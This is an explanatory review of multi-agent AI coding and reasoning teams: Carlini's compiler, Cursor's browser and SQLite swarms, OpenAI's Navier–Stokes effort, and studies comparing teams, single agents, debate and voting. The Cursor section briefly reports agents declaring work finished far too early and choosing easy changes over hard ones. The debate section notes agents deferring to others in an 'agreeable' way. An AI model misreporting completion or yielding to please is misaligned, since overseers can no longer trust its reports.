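Programmers who share a project usually keep it in a version control system such as git. Each works on a copy and submits changes, called commits. If two people change the same lines, the result is a merge conflict, and someone has to decide what the combined version should be.

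Carlini, in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, describes how 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 used git to write a compiler in early 2026. A compiler translates source code into instructions that a processor can run. The team had no orchestrator. Every agent received the same general prompt, which described the goal and told it to break the problem into small pieces, choose one and keep going. Each then repeated this cycle:

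1. It claims a task by adding a small text file with the task's name to the shared project. If two agents claim the same task, git refuses the second claim and that agent has to choose another.
2. It works on its own copy of the project and runs the tests.
3. It brings in the other agents' changes, resolves any conflicts, submits its work and deletes the claim.
4. The program starts a new session with an empty context. The new session learns the state of the project from notes and progress files that earlier ones left.

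Carlini gave some agents standing jobs, such as removing duplicate code or writing documentation. Otherwise the agents coordinated only through the shared files.

The tests largely took the place of an orchestrator. While hundreds of them were failing, each agent could pick a different failure and work on it alone. This stopped working when the agents tried to compile the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, which gave them a single pass-or-fail result instead of many separate failures. All 16 agents hit the same bug, fixed it separately and overwrote one another's fixes.

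Carlini solved the problem by changing the test to compile most of the kernel's files with GCC, a long-established compiler, and the rest, chosen at random, with the agents' compiler. If the kernel ran, the randomly chosen files were fine. If it didn't, the fault was among those files, and recompiling some of them with GCC narrowed it down. This let agents look for different bugs in different files. Bugs that appeared only when two particular files were combined needed a further method.

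The project took two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, and cost just under $20,000. The agents read 2 billion tokens and wrote 140 million. The resulting compiler has 100,000 lines, passes 99% of most compiler test suites and can build a working Linux kernel for three families of processor, although for one of them it relies on GCC for an early stage of start-up. Even with every optimisation switched on, it produces slower code than GCC does with none. Towards the end of the project, new features often broke existing ones. Much of the success is probably due to the newer model, because Carlini had set earlier models the same project, and the compiler Opus 4.5 built could not compile any large real program.

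### Cursor's planners and workers

Cursor, a company that makes AI programming tools, set its agents to build a web browser from scratch. It began with one agent and went through several schemes before one worked. Lin, in *Towards self-driving codebases*, explains why Cursor gave up each of the others:

| Scheme | What went wrong |
|---|---|
| One agent with a long plan and repeated prompts to keep going | It lost track of the work and announced success far too early |
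| Several agents, which a person started on separate parts of a plan | They couldn't communicate or give feedback on the project as a whole |
| Equal agents that claimed tasks in one shared file, with a lock so that only one could edit it at a time | Agents held the lock too long or forgot to release it, and 20 of them worked at the pace of one to three |
| The same file without a lock, where an edit failed if the file had changed since the agent read it | Agents wasted less time but were still confused, and they chose small, safe changes over hard problems |
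| A planner, an executor that handed out tasks, workers, and a judge that decided whether to continue | Each cycle waited for the slowest worker, and the plan couldn't change partway through |
| One executor that planned, handed out tasks, reviewed and merged without a break | It had too many duties, so it paused at random, did the work itself and declared the job finished too soon |

Cursor turned to teams of agents for speed. With newer models, one agent could build a simple version of the browser, but Lin expected a complete one to take a single agent far too long.

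Having agents claim tasks failed at Cursor but worked for Carlini. One likely reason is that Carlini's agents made a separate file for each claim, so they clashed only when they wanted the same task, while Cursor's agents all had to queue for the same file. Carlini's compiler also came with many tests, each a well-defined task. Cursor's agents had to work out for themselves which parts of a browser to build next.

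In the scheme that Cursor kept, a root planner is responsible for the whole project and writes no code. It creates tasks and starts a subplanner for any part of the project that is large enough. Subplanners can start further subplanners. A worker picks up one task, has no information about the rest of the system and doesn't communicate with other agents. When it finishes, it submits its code and writes a single handoff to the planner that set the task, covering what it did, any departure from the instructions, and anything surprising or worrying. The planner uses these reports to set the next tasks.

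Cursor had also tried an integrator, an agent that merged everyone's work and checked its quality. Hundreds of workers had to wait for it, so Cursor removed it and let workers resolve conflicts themselves. Cursor also stopped requiring that the whole program work after every commit. Under that rule, a single typo could stop the project because many agents left their own tasks to fix it. Without the rule, the program usually contained a few errors, but their number stayed roughly constant. Lin suggests having an agent fix the errors in a copy of the program before each release.

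The browser run lasted about a week and peaked at around 1,000 commits an hour. Lin reported in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that it produced over a million lines of code. Lin later called it a proof of concept that "fell far short of polished software".

In July 2026 Cursor compared that system with an improved one, as Lin describes in *Agent swarms and the new model economics*. Both had to rebuild SQLite, a database program, from its 835-page manual. The agents had no internet access and did not know that Cursor would grade the results with a public test suite of several million queries.

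In Cursor's older system, two planners sometimes built the same component without knowing about each other. To prevent such clashes in the improved system, Cursor told planners never to leave the same decision to two branches of the plan, and agents recorded design decisions in shared documents. Workers had also handled merge conflicts badly, often overwriting the other agent's change or giving up their own, so a neutral agent now settled them. This partly reversed the earlier decision to leave conflicts to the workers.

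With the same models and the same four hours, the improved system passed 73% to 85% of the tests, and the older one passed 11% to 77%. The gap was widest with Grok 4.5. The older system made 68,000 commits in two hours, about 70 times the new system's rate, but it accumulated more than 70,000 merge conflicts, and Cursor paused it. The new system had fewer than 1,000 conflicts in four hours. Most of the older system's commits were therefore probably agents undoing or repeating one another's work, and commit count is a poor measure of progress.

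This is the best-controlled comparison Cursor has published, and it is good evidence that how a team coordinates can matter a great deal. Both sides were teams, so it doesn't show whether a team beats a single agent. Cursor also made all its improvements at once, so it is unclear which of them helped.

The same runs showed that a team can save money by using different models for different jobs. Every version of the improved system eventually passed the whole test suite. The run cost $10,565 with GPT-5.5 as both planner and worker, and $1,339 with Claude Opus 4.8 as planner and Composer 2.5, a much cheaper model, as worker. The workers accounted for $9,373 of the first total and $411 of the second. Lin argues that few moments in a large project need the best model, and that most of the rest is following clear instructions. But a better planner did not always make the team cheaper. Claude Fable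 5 used so few tokens that it cost slightly less as a planner than Opus 4.8, but its workers used several times as many, and the whole run cost more.

### Ten thousand agents on one problem

The largest team with a published account solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the problem is whether a flow that starts smooth can reach infinite speed in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) proves that it can when a smooth force acts on the fluid, and describes how the company organised the search.

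OpenAI ran several groups of agents on an unreleased model. The agents could run code, read a stored copy of the internet, and send messages only within their own group. The official problem has four versions, two asking for a proof that solutions always stay smooth and two asking for a proof that they can break down. OpenAI gave the two kinds to separate groups, so the agents were not all trying to prove a statement that might be false.

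OpenAI changed the plan as results came in. It had also set its agents some easier problems, and a group of nearly 100 solved one of them, on the Euler equations for fluids without viscosity, in about 50 hours. OpenAI then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes, gave them the Euler solution, and later switched them to a further-trained version of the model. It encouraged the groups to try different approaches. After a time, it used Codex, its coding agent, to collect the most useful ideas from every group and wrote new prompts from them. The group that succeeded had received such prompts and had about 10,000 agents running at once.

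The agents produced the proof about 88 hours after the first of them started. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to write it in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step, and to verify it. The work on Navier–Stokes took 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion output tokens, or about one message for every 48,000 tokens. Across all the problems OpenAI tried, the totals were 4.9 million messages and 300 billion tokens. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI put the computing cost at several million dollars. Credit is in dispute. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster, who had worked on related problems with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, asked whether the model had learned from drafts the two had entered into Codex. OpenAI denies seeing their work, but Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium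 Prize Problem*, stresses that the company can't rule out that de-identified data from it helped to improve its models.

OpenAI's staff did part of the orchestrator's job. They chose the problems, assigned the versions, moved the agents and decided when to combine the groups' ideas. The account doesn't explain how 10,000 agents in one group shared out the work among themselves. It's also unclear how much the group's size mattered, because OpenAI used a new model that had already done unusually well on mathematics, and because far fewer agents had solved the Euler problem. The solution also relied heavily on a method that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed over several years, according to Quanta Magazine.

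In November 2026, Anthropic announced that a team of 1,000 agents, running on an early version of Claude Fable 5.2, had reproduced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The agents shared a database. This arrangement lets each agent use another's finding as soon as it appears, without waiting for an orchestrator to pass it on. Anthropic's guide to coordination warns that two agents may keep responding to each other's notes and use up tokens without making progress. It recommends a firm stopping rule, such as a time limit or a set number of rounds without a new finding.

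### How much time parallel work saves

Speed is the clearest benefit in these projects. At 100 tokens a second, one agent would need about 41 years to write the 130 billion tokens that went into the Navier–Stokes effort. Software companies have begun to use this speed on their own products. The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding* reports that 64 copies of a pre-release Claude Fable 5 did most of the translation of Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, into another programming language. They wrote over a million lines in 11 days for about $165,000.

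The time saved depends on how much of the work has to happen in order. Suppose a share f of a job can't be split, and the rest divides evenly among n agents. According to Amdahl's law, a standard result in computing, the team is faster than one agent by a factor of

1 / (f + (1 − f)/n)

If planning the joinery firm's ledger check and merging the results make up 10% of the work, four workers finish about 3.1 times as fast as one agent, and 16 workers about 6.4 times as fast. The speedup can never exceed ten times, however many workers are added. When Carlini's 16 agents were all stuck on the same kernel bug, f was close to 1 and the extra agents saved no time. The formula also leaves out the time agents spend waiting for one another, which slowed 20 agents at Cursor to the pace of three or fewer.

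Some of the reported time savings don't require a team. Willison quotes Anthropic on two changes that cut the time for complex research questions by up to 90%. The lead agent started three to five subagents at once, and each subagent used three or more tools at once. Five subagents can make the work at most five times as fast, which is a cut of 80%. The rest must have come from the simultaneous tool calls, which a single agent can also make.

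Fresh contexts don't require a second agent either, as Anchan and Sen pointed out. Lin suspects that Cursor's teams do well more because planners don't fill their contexts with detail and workers don't have to keep track of the whole project than because they work in parallel. If that's right, one agent could get much of the benefit, but more slowly. One agent could also have searched broadly by trying all four versions of the Navier–Stokes problem one after another, although it might have settled on a single approach early and stuck to it, which separate groups are less likely to do.

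None of these organisations compared its team with one agent given the same resources, so we can't tell from these projects whether the teams did better work than one agent would have. The organisations also chose which projects to publish. For Carlini's compiler, a fair comparison would have been one agent in the same loop, with the same tests, notes and $20,000. It would have needed up to 32 weeks instead of the team's two, but no other agent would have overwritten its fixes.

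## Does a team beat a single agent given the same resources?

Many studies have made this comparison, and the results depend on the task and on the resources the single agent is allowed. On questions that one model can answer by reasoning, teams seldom beat a single agent or a vote among independent answers when each uses similar resources. Teams have done clearly better on some tasks that split into separate lines of work, especially when a person who understood the task designed the split.

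### Four kinds of baseline

The same team can look good or bad depending on the baseline. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi illustrates this with results that Choi and colleagues published in 2025, averaged over 14 pairings of a model with a test. A single answer was right 67.0% of the time, a debate among five agents 71.5%, and a vote over five separate answers 74.7%. The debate was therefore 4.5 points better than a single answer but about 3 points worse than the vote. The vote used the answers the debaters gave before their discussion, so it also took less computation than the debate.

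Sajjadi Mohammadabadi sorts baselines into four kinds:

- **One pass.** A single model answers once.
- **Voted samples.** The baseline is self-consistency, but the two systems may still use different numbers of tokens.
- **A matched budget.** Both systems have the same limit on a stated resource.
- **A full curve.** The researcher runs each system at many sizes and plots accuracy against cost. The systems that no other system beats on both counts form a line called the Pareto frontier.

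Matching budgets equalises only the resource that the researcher chose. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi lists six candidates: thinking tokens, total tokens, money, time, independent samples and tool calls. A team that works in parallel may use as many tokens as a single agent and still finish much sooner. The budgets often don't need to be exactly equal, though. If a baseline does as well as the team with less, the team's structure did not justify the extra resources. A claim that the team did better needs a baseline that used at least as much as the team.

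An early study of language-model agents, *AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2024), found that complex agents did no better than simple baselines on short programming problems, though some cost orders of magnitude more.

### Six kinds of task

Kim and colleagues ran the broadest controlled comparison. The latest version of their paper covers 260 combinations of model, layout and test. They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, ranging from GPT-5 nano and Gemini 2.0 Flash to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each model worked alone and in four kinds of team, with the same tools and task prompts.

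Of the four layouts, only the independent team has no other agent that can catch a worker's mistake. The orchestrator can catch it in a centralised or hybrid team, and the other agents can in a decentralised one.

| Test | Single agent's score | Independent team | Centralised team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (a junior analyst's work) | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% |
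| Workbench (office tasks) | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 52.2% | −14.9% | −3.1% |
| PlanCraft (crafting objects in Minecraft) | 56.8% | −70.0% | −50.3% |

Changes are given as percentages of the single agent's score. On financial analysis, the score rose from 34.9% with a single agent to 63.1% with a team, a gain of 80.8%. On planning, it fell from 56.8% to 17.0%, a loss of 70.0%. Decentralised teams did best on BrowseComp-Plus (+9.2%) and Workbench (+5.6%). The average change over all tests and teams was −0.3%.

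Judging from the logs, the two extremes seem to differ in how usefully the work could be divided. On a financial question, one worker followed news and regulation, another read company filings and a third assessed the effect on operations. A single agent had to explore these in turn and covered less. In PlanCraft, a single agent could make a stone wall in three turns, by looking up the recipe, placing the blocks and crafting the wall. The team split this into jobs for three agents, one of which checked an inventory that all of them could already see.

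Kim and colleagues gave teams and single agents the same maximum number of steps in total, so each member of a team had fewer. They also report equal budgets of reasoning tokens, about 4,800 per run. But centralised teams took 27.7 turns on average, compared with 7.2 for the single agent, and had about a third as many successes per thousand tokens at nearly the same success rate. These figures are hard to reconcile with equal budgets unless some of the teams' messages weren't counted. If so, the teams had more tokens to use, which makes their losses stronger evidence against teamwork and their gains weaker evidence for it.

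The results are also more precise on some tests than on others. Each configuration attempted 50 to 100 problems on four of the tests, but only 20 on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, where a typical score could be off by 20 points either way.

### The 45% threshold, tools and errors

Kim and colleagues fitted a regression to predict each configuration's score. Its inputs include the model's general ability, the number of tools and agents, and P, the single agent's score on the same test. The main terms for adding agents come to

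0.040 − 0.236P

with P in standard deviations above its average. The expression turns negative at P = 0.17, which corresponds to a score of about 45%. Above that threshold, more agents tend to make the result worse, presumably because there is less left to gain and coordination still has a cost. The rule fits 94% of the 16 pairings of a model with SWE-bench Verified or Terminal-Bench.

The threshold is a rough guide at best. The figure of 0.040 has a 95% interval from −0.074 to 0.155, so the true threshold could be far from 45%. Decentralised teams gained on Workbench even though the single agent already scored 62.9%. Kim and colleagues call the threshold effect their most robust finding, but the term that passes their strictest statistical check is the single agent's score by itself. That term shows only that tests easy for one agent are also easy for teams. The −0.236 term, which produces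 the threshold, doesn't pass once the analysis allows for there being only six tests.

They also conclude that teams suffer on tasks with many tools, because splitting the budget leaves each agent too little to use them. The evidence for this is weaker. It is a coefficient of −0.096 on the number of tools multiplied by efficiency, where efficiency is success divided by the relative number of turns. Single agents have the highest efficiency, so taken at face value, a negative coefficient means that their advantage shrinks as tools are added. The scores are also inconclusive. Decentralised teams gained on Workbench, which has 16 tools, and centralised teams lost heavily on Terminal-Bench, which has two.

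Kim and colleagues use the tokens in the logs to estimate how much extra work coordination failures cause. They report that independent teams amplify errors 17.2 times, decentralised teams 7.8 times, hybrid teams 5.1 times, and centralised teams, whose orchestrator can stop a mistake before it reaches the final output, 4.4 times. These figures do not measure how many more wrong answers a team gives. Independent teams failed on 63.0% of tasks and single agents on 53.4%, a ratio of about 1.2. Centralised teams failed on 53.7%, so central checking removed nearly all of the independent teams' disadvantage but did not make teams better than one agent on average.

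### Picking the best layout from a weak forecast

The regression predicts scores poorly, explaining only about 37% of the variation among configurations held out of the fitting (cross-validated R² = 0.373). Yet it correctly predicts which of the five layouts is best for 87% of held-out configurations, compared with 20% for random choice and 54% for a model based only on general ability.

Both figures can be right because choosing a layout only requires the correct ranking. Suppose the five layouts would score 60, 62, 70, 66 and 64 on some task, and the regression predicts 40, 42, 50, 46 and 44. Every prediction is 20 points too low, but the third layout still has the highest predicted score. An error that affects all the layouts equally, such as misjudging how hard the test is, lowers R² but doesn't change the ranking.

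The 87% applies when the regression has been fitted to other configurations on the same test. When Kim and colleagues held out a whole test, the regression predicted its scores poorly, so it's unclear how often its choice would be correct for a new kind of task, which is where a designer would most want help.

### Equal thinking and equal calls

Tran and Kiela tested their theoretical case against teams by giving teams and single agents the same number of thinking tokens. These are the tokens a model uses for intermediate reasoning, excluding the prompt and the final answer. The questions came from FRAMES and MuSiQue, two collections in which each question requires several linked facts. The models were Qwen3-30B, a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro.

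The single agent could spend the whole budget in one call. In the main team design, a planner broke the question into steps. A series of workers, each with an equal share of the budget, then passed their results along to an agent that wrote the answer. The other four designs used parallel subtasks, specialised roles, two debaters, or several independent answers and a judge.

Tran and Kiela report that the single agent was the best system, or statistically level with the best, at every budget above 100 thinking tokens. At 500 tokens, the single agent averaged 39.0% and the best team design, debate, averaged 38.0%. Teams led only at the smallest budget, 100 tokens, where debate was again the best team design and averaged 37.0% to the single agent's 29.0%. That budget is too small for either system to reason usefully.

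With Gemini, the single agent's visible reasoning stopped growing well short of its limit, while a team produced more text across its several calls under the same limit. Tran and Kiela therefore tried a prompt that told the single agent to set out ambiguities and possible interpretations before answering. This helped the Gemini models most but did not consistently help the open-weight ones.

According to the paper's title, single agents outperform teams, but the margin is small. Over the 96 comparisons that Sajjadi Mohammadabadi extracted from the paper, teams trailed by an average of 0.7 percentage points. Without the main design, which the audit counts as one agent refining its own work, teams were 0.2 points ahead. It is therefore more accurate to describe teams as no better than single agents than as worse.

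A further study, *At Equal Inference Cost* (Dylan, Brennan and colleagues, September 2026), used an automatic procedure to improve the prompts of either a single agent or a team with a planner, an executor and a critic. The procedure could make the same number of model calls in each case. All the agents ran on Qwen2.5-7B, a small and fairly old model.

On 134 household tasks in a text simulation, the improved single agent succeeded 75.4% of the time and the team 76.9%, a difference of two tasks. The two systems used equal computing only during the search. In the test itself, the team made 32.2 calls per task and the single agent 18.0, so the team had no clear lead even with extra computing. When the team could also use two to three times as much computing in the search, both systems scored 73.9%. On a shopping test, the team scored lower than the single agent (0.185 against 0.245), though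 this could be chance.

The search produced useful instructions for the executor but left the planner's and critic's prompts empty. Dylan and colleagues suggest that a 7-billion-parameter model has little capacity to play distinct roles. If so, we can infer little from the result about teams of stronger models.

### Teams designed by software and by experts

Several research groups have tried to automate the design of agent teams. Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested six frameworks that do this in *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage*. Some assemble a team for each question, while others search for a good design beforehand and reuse it. The researchers compared the frameworks with a majority vote over five samples. The tests covered difficult science and mathematics questions, software repairs and web research, and used GPT-4o, GPT-5, GPT-OSS-120B and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

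The vote usually scored higher, often at less than a tenth of the cost. The teams' costs include the search for a design, which a company would pay for only once if it reused the design many times. The main exception was mathematics from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert-level problems, where some of the automatic teams substantially raised the scores of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Jwalapuram and colleagues then examined what the automatic teams actually did:

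- In one framework, GPT-5 agents agreed unanimously and at once in over 90% of cases. Replacing the specialist roles with plain "assistants" slightly raised accuracy, from 53.4% to 54.4%.
- Another framework produced 14 finished designs, and half of them simply ran one prompt three times and combined the answers.
- A third used a verifier to choose among candidate answers. With GPT-4o, it picked the first candidate more than 45% of the time, and it rarely chose anything from the later, more elaborate rounds.

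Much of the extra money therefore bought an expensive form of self-consistency.

These tests might have been unsuitable for teams, so Jwalapuram and colleagues built one that was meant to be divided. Each problem gives a table of share prices for several companies over 30 days and a list of investors' trades, and asks which investor could have been the first, or last, to reach a given profit or loss. Agents can find each investor's trades and calculate the target price in parallel, and only the final comparison requires all the results.

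GPT-5 scored 57.0% on this test with five-sample voting. The best automatic framework added 6.0 points at 1.9 times the cost, and only two other gains in the set were statistically significant. The researchers' own pipeline raised GPT-5's score to 96.5% at a cost comparable to voting. In it, one agent turns the question into a structured description. Ordinary code then starts a separate chain for each investor, in which one agent extracts the relevant prices and another does the calculation. The code makes the final comparison.

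This is the largest gain in any of these comparisons, but the division of labour wasn't the only cause. The designers knew how to solve the problem and built the method into the pipeline, and code handled the coordination and the last step. A single agent with the same written method and code might also have scored well above 57.0%, but the experiment didn't include that baseline. The gain also depended on the model. The pipeline raised GPT-OSS-120B only from 26.1% to 36.1% and didn't help GPT-4o, which kept making retrieval and arithmetic mistakes.

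### Nine studies together

In November 2026, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi re-examined the published tables of nine studies, including those by Kim et al., Tran et al. and Jwalapuram et al. Across 474 comparisons with sampled or resource-matched baselines, the multi-agent systems scored 4.2 percentage points lower on average and did no better than the baseline in 74% of comparisons.

Five of the studies compared the same multi-agent systems with two baselines, a single pass and a vote. The systems beat the single pass in 123 cases, but in 53 of those they did not beat the vote. Only 15 of these 53 wins over the single pass were clearly larger than chance, so many of them probably weren't real improvements.

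On average, multi-agent systems trailed sampled baselines by 5.1 points but resource-matched baselines by only 1.2. The two averages come from different studies, so the gap between them may partly reflect different tasks and models.

The average doesn't estimate how teams perform in general. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi chose the nine studies by hand, and six of them were sceptical audits. One study supplied so many of the comparisons that leaving it out reduces the deficit from 4.2 points to 2.9. Only 18 comparisons came from Kim and colleagues, all on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, so the average excludes the large gains on financial analysis. The statistical model's prediction for a new study ranges from a substantial loss to a modest gain.

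Papers that favour teams can be just as selective. One framework scored 8.9 points above its baselines in the paper that introduced it, but 2.4 points below them in a later audit.

### Results in favour of teams

*Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026), the only study in the audit with a positive average, plots full curves of accuracy against computing time. Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 70B on 1,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects. They compared voting and debate with mixture of agents, in which several copies of the model answer, each copy in the next layer reads all the answers and writes a new one, and a final copy combines the last set.

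| Method | Best accuracy, at up to about 20 times the cost of one pass |
|---|---|
| One pass | 64.3% |
| Self-consistency, 10 samples | 68.7% |
| Debate, 4 agents and 2 rounds | 70.0% |
| Mixture of agents, 5 copies and 4 layers | 71.4% |

Voting stopped improving at about ten samples, but mixture of agents kept improving up to the largest size tested. Asking one agent to revise its own answer repeatedly gave worse results than a single pass. Extra computing helped most on hard questions. On questions the model got right less than a quarter of the time, accuracy rose from 8.4% with one pass to an average of 17.4% across the largest setups of all methods.

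The leads of 1.3 and 2.7 points over voting are small for a test of this size, since chance alone could move any one score by almost 3 points. Each method's score is also the best of several configurations, and the number of configurations differed between methods. The result may not carry over to other models. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's own experiment with the 8-billion-parameter Llama, mixture of agents scored 7.2 points below voting when using the same number of tokens.

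Gloeckle, Bakšys and colleagues (2026), in *WybeCoder*, studied a task with a natural way to divide the work: writing a program along with a proof that it is correct. The proof is in Lean, so a bad step from one agent can't slip into the final result. A single agent writes the program and proof, reads Lean's error messages and tries again. The team works as follows:

1. One agent writes the program and its invariants, which are statements that stay true each time a loop repeats.
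2. Software extracts the facts that need proof, and an automatic solver disposes of the easy ones.
3. Separate agents try to prove the rest in parallel.
4. If an agent decides that its goal can't be proved, it requests a change to the program. Proofs that still apply carry over to the new version.

The outcome depended on the model. The table gives the share of problems solved on two benchmarks:

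| Model | Verina: one agent | Verina: team | Clever-Loom: one agent | Clever-Loom: team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 64.6% | 57.7% | 53.8% | 46.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 55.6% | 57.7% | 32.8% | 34.2% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 63.3% | 51.9% | 59.6% | 41.0% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 74.1% | 66.7% | 62.1% | 57.8% |

The single agent had 16 separate attempts of up to 32 turns each, and the team had up to 128 agents with eight turns each. The team could therefore take twice as many turns in total, but it still did worse with three of the four models.

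The team had a clearer advantage in how long it could keep improving one solution. With GPT-5 on Clever-Loom, continuing a team run was better than starting a second one until about 1,200 model calls, while for the single agent, restarting became better after 22. With Claude 4.5 Opus, the team also used 357 subagents to verify Heapsort, a sorting algorithm that is hard to prove correct. The researchers had first divided the algorithm into three parts and specified each one, so people did some of the most important decomposition.

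Newer models have also done well in teams on tasks chosen to suit teamwork. *SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested orchestrators on eight kinds of task, including one with more than 24 documents and over 200,000 tokens of text. Teams led by GPT-5.4 averaged 50.5 points, while the best single model averaged 24.4. The comparison is unfair because the single models were the smaller ones that served as workers in the teams, and the study never tested GPT-5.4 alone.

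Claude Haiku 4.5 allows a better comparison because it was tested in both roles. It averaged 23.8 points alone and 33.1 as an orchestrator. On the long documents its score rose from 16.1 to 40.4, as one would expect if shorter contexts help. It did better as an orchestrator on six of the eight tasks and worse on two, which were downloading batches of files and tracing the causes of system failures. But as an orchestrator it could choose workers from several models, so part of the gain may come from those models and not from dividing the work.

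A team can also be worth using if it matches a single agent for less money. In *Delegent* (November 2026), a frontier model hands parts of its work to a much smaller one, Qwen3.8-27B. The frontier model got 663 of 694 search questions right both with and without the smaller model, but using the smaller model cut the cost to 41% of what it was without it. On DeepSWE, a set of long programming tasks, the cost fell to 38% with no fewer tasks solved. Spending on the frontier model dropped from $2.11 to $0.70 per task, and the smaller model added about $0.10.

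The saving was smaller on the short tasks of SWE-bench Verified, where the total cost was 57% of the original. The saving depends on how much the frontier model would otherwise have to read. These figures account for prompt caching, which discounts text that a model has already processed. The single agent also received this discount. Most of the other comparisons in this section gave every agent the same model, so they could not have shown this kind of saving.

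## Does discussion among agents beat a simple vote?

Discussion usually doesn't beat a simple vote when the agents are copies of one model and their answers are easy to count. In most controlled comparisons, a vote among independent answers has matched or beaten discussion while using far fewer tokens. Several newer discussion designs beat the vote, mostly by a few points, but they were tested on small models and against votes that used less computation.

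### How the agents discuss

The method that Du and colleagues introduced in 2023 has four steps:

1. Each agent answers the question independently and gives its reasoning.
2. The program copies the other agents' full responses into each agent's context and asks for an updated answer that takes them into account.
3. All the agents reply at the same time, and the program can repeat step 2 with the new replies.
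4. After a fixed number of rounds the program stops. The agents usually agree by then, and if they don't, most versions take a majority vote.

One of the paper's examples asks how many gems are in a chest with 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One agent reaches 225 by guessing, while the other finds 140 rubies and 280 emeralds and answers 595. After reading the other's solution, the first agent corrects its number of rubies but still gets the emeralds wrong, and answers 560. A round later, it accepts the correct answer, 595.

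Du and colleagues tested two rounds of discussion among three copies of ChatGPT. On arithmetic with six two-digit numbers, a single agent was right 67.0% of the time, a vote 69.0% and discussion 81.8%. On grade-school word problems, the scores were 77.0%, 81.0% and 85.0%. The reported margins of error suggest about 100 questions per test, so discussion's four-point lead over the vote on word problems could be chance. In some cases, every agent started with a wrong answer and the group still reached the right one, which a vote cannot do.

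The agents tended to give in easily. The paper calls them "agreeable" and suggests this may come from training models to follow instructions and please people. Prompts that made them more stubborn led to longer discussions and better answers.

Liang, He and colleagues (2023), in *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate*, went further and told one agent to disagree. They had noticed that a model rarely finds a new idea when asked to reconsider an answer it is already confident in. One debater gives an answer and the other must dispute it. A judge ends the debate when it finds a solution, or picks one if the rounds run out.

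The test had 200 questions, each with a tempting wrong answer. One asks how many times a circle turns as it rolls once around another circle three times as wide. The answer is four, because the trip around adds a turn, but many would say three. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 26.0% with a single answer, 29.5% with self-consistency and 37.0% with the debate. GPT-4 scored 51.0% alone, so a better model helped more than the debate did. The debate needed only moderate disagreement to work well.

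### What a discussion costs

Discussion uses more tokens than its number of agents suggests, because every agent answers several times and also reads the others. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gives a formula for how many independent samples would use the same number of tokens. With K agents and T rounds, counting the independent first answers as a round, the number is

KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r

where r is the reply's share of the tokens in one sample, prompt included. The first term counts the replies. The second counts the reading, since in every round after the first, each of the K agents reads K − 1 messages.

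Three agents over two rounds therefore use 6 + 6r samples, or nine if r is 0.5. Du and colleagues' vote among three answers used about a third of that. At the same r, five agents use 35 samples over three rounds and 65 over five. If the program keeps every earlier message in the context, five agents use over 52 samples in three rounds. The formula gives equal weight to tokens read and tokens written, so the difference in price is smaller where reading is cheaper.

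### Voting does most of the work

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, ran the five-agent experiments described earlier, in which a vote on the first answers beat discussion by about three points. That was the average over two models and seven tests. The results for each model show that further rounds made things worse:

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 72.1% | 62.0% |
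| Vote, no discussion | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Discussion, 2 rounds | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Discussion, 3 rounds | 71.1% | 67.9% |
| Discussion, 5 rounds | 70.5% | 67.6% |
| Discussion through a central agent, 2 rounds | 65.5% | 60.9% |

The largest loss was on arithmetic, where Du and colleagues had found their largest gain. Qwen agents scored 99% with a vote, 76% after two rounds of discussion and 67% after three. Discussion did slightly better than the vote on a few tests, including medical questions with Qwen, but these tests had at most 300 questions each. A larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, did not benefit from discussion. On word problems, it scored 94.3% with a vote and 94.0% after two rounds.

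### Why discussion might not improve an agent's answer

Choi and colleagues also offer a mathematical explanation. In their model, an agent keeps a weight for each possible answer, and the chance that it gives an answer is that answer's share of the total weight. After each round, the agent adds 1 to an answer's weight for every agent that gave that answer, including itself.

Suppose five identical agents each start with a weight of 6 on the right answer and 4 on the wrong ones, so each is right with probability 60%. Each agent then reads all five answers and adds 1 to the matching weight for each. On average, three answers are right, so the weights become 9 and 6 and the probability stays at 60%. If four are right, it rises to 67%, and if only two are, it falls to 53%, but the rises and falls cancel when averaged over all possible outcomes. Choi and colleagues prove that an agent's belief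 in the right answer is a martingale, meaning that its expected next value always equals its present value, provided that the agents it reads are, on average, as likely to be right as it is.

The theorem does not directly cover the group's vote, which discussion can make less accurate even while each agent's accuracy stays the same. In the example, a vote before the discussion is right 68.3% of the time. After one round, the agents have all shifted in the same direction and their mistakes overlap more, so the vote is right 67.5% of the time. The loss is larger when agents copy each other more readily. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proves that under repeated imitation, the vote's accuracy falls towards that of a single answer.

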